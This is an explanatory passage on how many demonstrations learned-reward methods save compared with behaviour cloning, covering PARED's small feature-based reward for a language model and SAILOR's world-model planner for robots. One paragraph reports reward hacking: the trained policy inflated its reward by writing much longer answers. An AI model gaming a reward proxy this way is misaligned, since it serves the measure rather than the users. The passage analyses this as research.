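Measuring how many demonstrations a method saves requires results at more than one dataset size. Wiliński and colleagues trained on 500 and 4,000 demonstrations and restricted the reward to a very small class of functions. Their method, PARED, describes each answer with eight numbers: a helpfulness score, a harmlessness score, its length and the proportions of several topics. The reward depends on these numbers, their squares and the products of each pair, so it has 44 weights and a constant. The policy, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, has about 3 billion parameters. PARED fits one reward for adult users and one for children, and refits both as the policy changes.

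GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared each trained model's answers with the original model's, and the table gives the percentage of wins, excluding ties.

| Training | 500 demonstrations | 4,000 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 57.9% | 79.0% |
| Learned reward, starting from the original model | 64.6% | 72.1% |
| Learned reward, starting from the cloned model | 65.5% | 85.8% |

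Used without any cloning, the learned reward beat cloning by 6.7 points with 500 demonstrations but trailed it by 6.9 points with 4,000. If cloning improves by the same amount each time the data double, it would need about 970 demonstrations to match the 64.6% that the learned reward reached with 500. By this rough estimate, based on only two dataset sizes, the learned reward needed about half as many demonstrations to reach that score. The two methods' confidence intervals at 500 demonstrations overlap slightly, and they don't include the variation between training runs.

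A single bad feature, answer length, caused the shortfall at 4,000 demonstrations, although the crossover looks like what one would expect of a small reward class, which needs little data but can't express everything that matters. When Wiliński and colleagues removed length from the features, training from the original model with the learned reward reached 84.6% and beat cloning. With length included, the policy could easily raise its reward by writing longer answers. In a run that started from the cloned model with a fixed reward, the average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens.

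The data saving is harder to interpret because the helpfulness and harmlessness scores provided extra information. They came from Gemma-3-27B, which has nine times as many parameters as the policy. As a control, the researchers trained a policy to maximise the average of the two scores, without learning from the demonstrated answers. This policy won 72.4% of the time on the larger dataset's prompts, about the same as the eight-feature reward. The eight-feature reward's performance at 4,000 demonstrations is therefore no evidence that it had learned anything useful from them.

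The seven-feature reward beat this control by about 12 points, which suggests that the demonstrations contained information about how to weigh the features. However, the cloner had to learn what makes an answer helpful from the demonstrations alone, while the reward learner could also use the larger model's scores. To separate the effect of the scores from that of the learning method, one could give the cloner the same scores, for instance to choose among its own answers, and compare the methods at several dataset sizes.

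The results also varied between settings. With 4,000 demonstrations from DeepSeek-V3.2 on a different set of prompts, the eight-feature reward won 71.7% of the time and cloning 56.1%. With Gemma 3-4B as the policy and the original demonstrations, both won close to 50% of the time.

### Searching for a robot's next move

Robot experiments make it easier to vary the number of demonstrations, because a few dozen can be enough for a task. In *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR*, Jain, Mohta and colleagues (2025) compared cloning with a method that learns a policy along with a world model, which predicts what will happen after an action, and a reward model, which scores predicted states by how much they resemble the expert's.

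Their system, SAILOR, uses both to correct a cloned policy while the robot is acting:

1. The cloned policy proposes the next eight actions.
2. A planner samples 256 variations of this plan and predicts the outcome of each with the world model.
3. The reward model scores the predicted states, and another network estimates the reward that would follow them.
4. The planner concentrates on the best variations and samples again, for six rounds in all.
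5. The robot carries out the first action of the resulting plan, and the search starts again.

Each action takes about 1,500 imagined attempts. During training, the system also collects its own data in the simulator, updates the world model on equal amounts of this data and expert data, and occasionally trains the original policy to imitate the planner's choices.

The tests covered 12 simulated tasks, such as opening a door or fitting a tool into a slot, each with three dataset sizes that ranged from 1 to 100 demonstrations depending on the task. SAILOR succeeded more often than a policy cloned from the same data on every task and at every size, and the gap was particularly large when there were few demonstrations. On three tasks, the researchers then gave cloning up to 200 demonstrations, which they describe as roughly five to ten times as many. Cloning stopped improving after about 100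 and still succeeded less often than SAILOR.

Jain and colleagues see the large gaps at small dataset sizes as a sign that a verifier takes less data to learn than a policy. The gaps are consistent with that, but SAILOR also had the other three advantages. For the task of moving a can into a bin, it had 10 to 20 demonstrations and 500,000 simulator steps, enough for at least 2,500 attempts of its own, while the cloned policy had no practice or search.

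The levelling-off also looks more like a limit on the cloned policy's performance than a reduction in the data needed. Perhaps the demonstrations lacked examples of recovery from mistakes, or the cloned policy couldn't use them.

Jain and colleagues also trained a reward in the same way but used it to update the policy directly by reinforcement learning, without a world model or search. Even with five times as much practice, this version of IRL could not match SAILOR. Learning a reward from the demonstrations was therefore not enough by itself to produce SAILOR's results, which suggests that computation and the world model also mattered.

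Some theory addresses whether such gains come from the world model or from the reward. *World Action Planner* (2026) proves an advantage for planning over imitation when there are many tasks, even against imitators that know the dynamics exactly. The advantage comes from the planner's ability to score the outcome of any task. With few tasks and a large state space, imitation is better. But the theorem assumes that the planner is given a way to score outcomes and doesn't have to learn it from demonstrations.

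For SAILOR, a direct test would keep the search, the simulator steps and the cloned policy the same, and replace the learned reward with the true success signal. If the two versions performed alike with very few demonstrations, the reward must have been easy to learn. If the true signal helped a great deal with few demonstrations and less with more, the gap between the versions would show how many demonstrations the reward needs.
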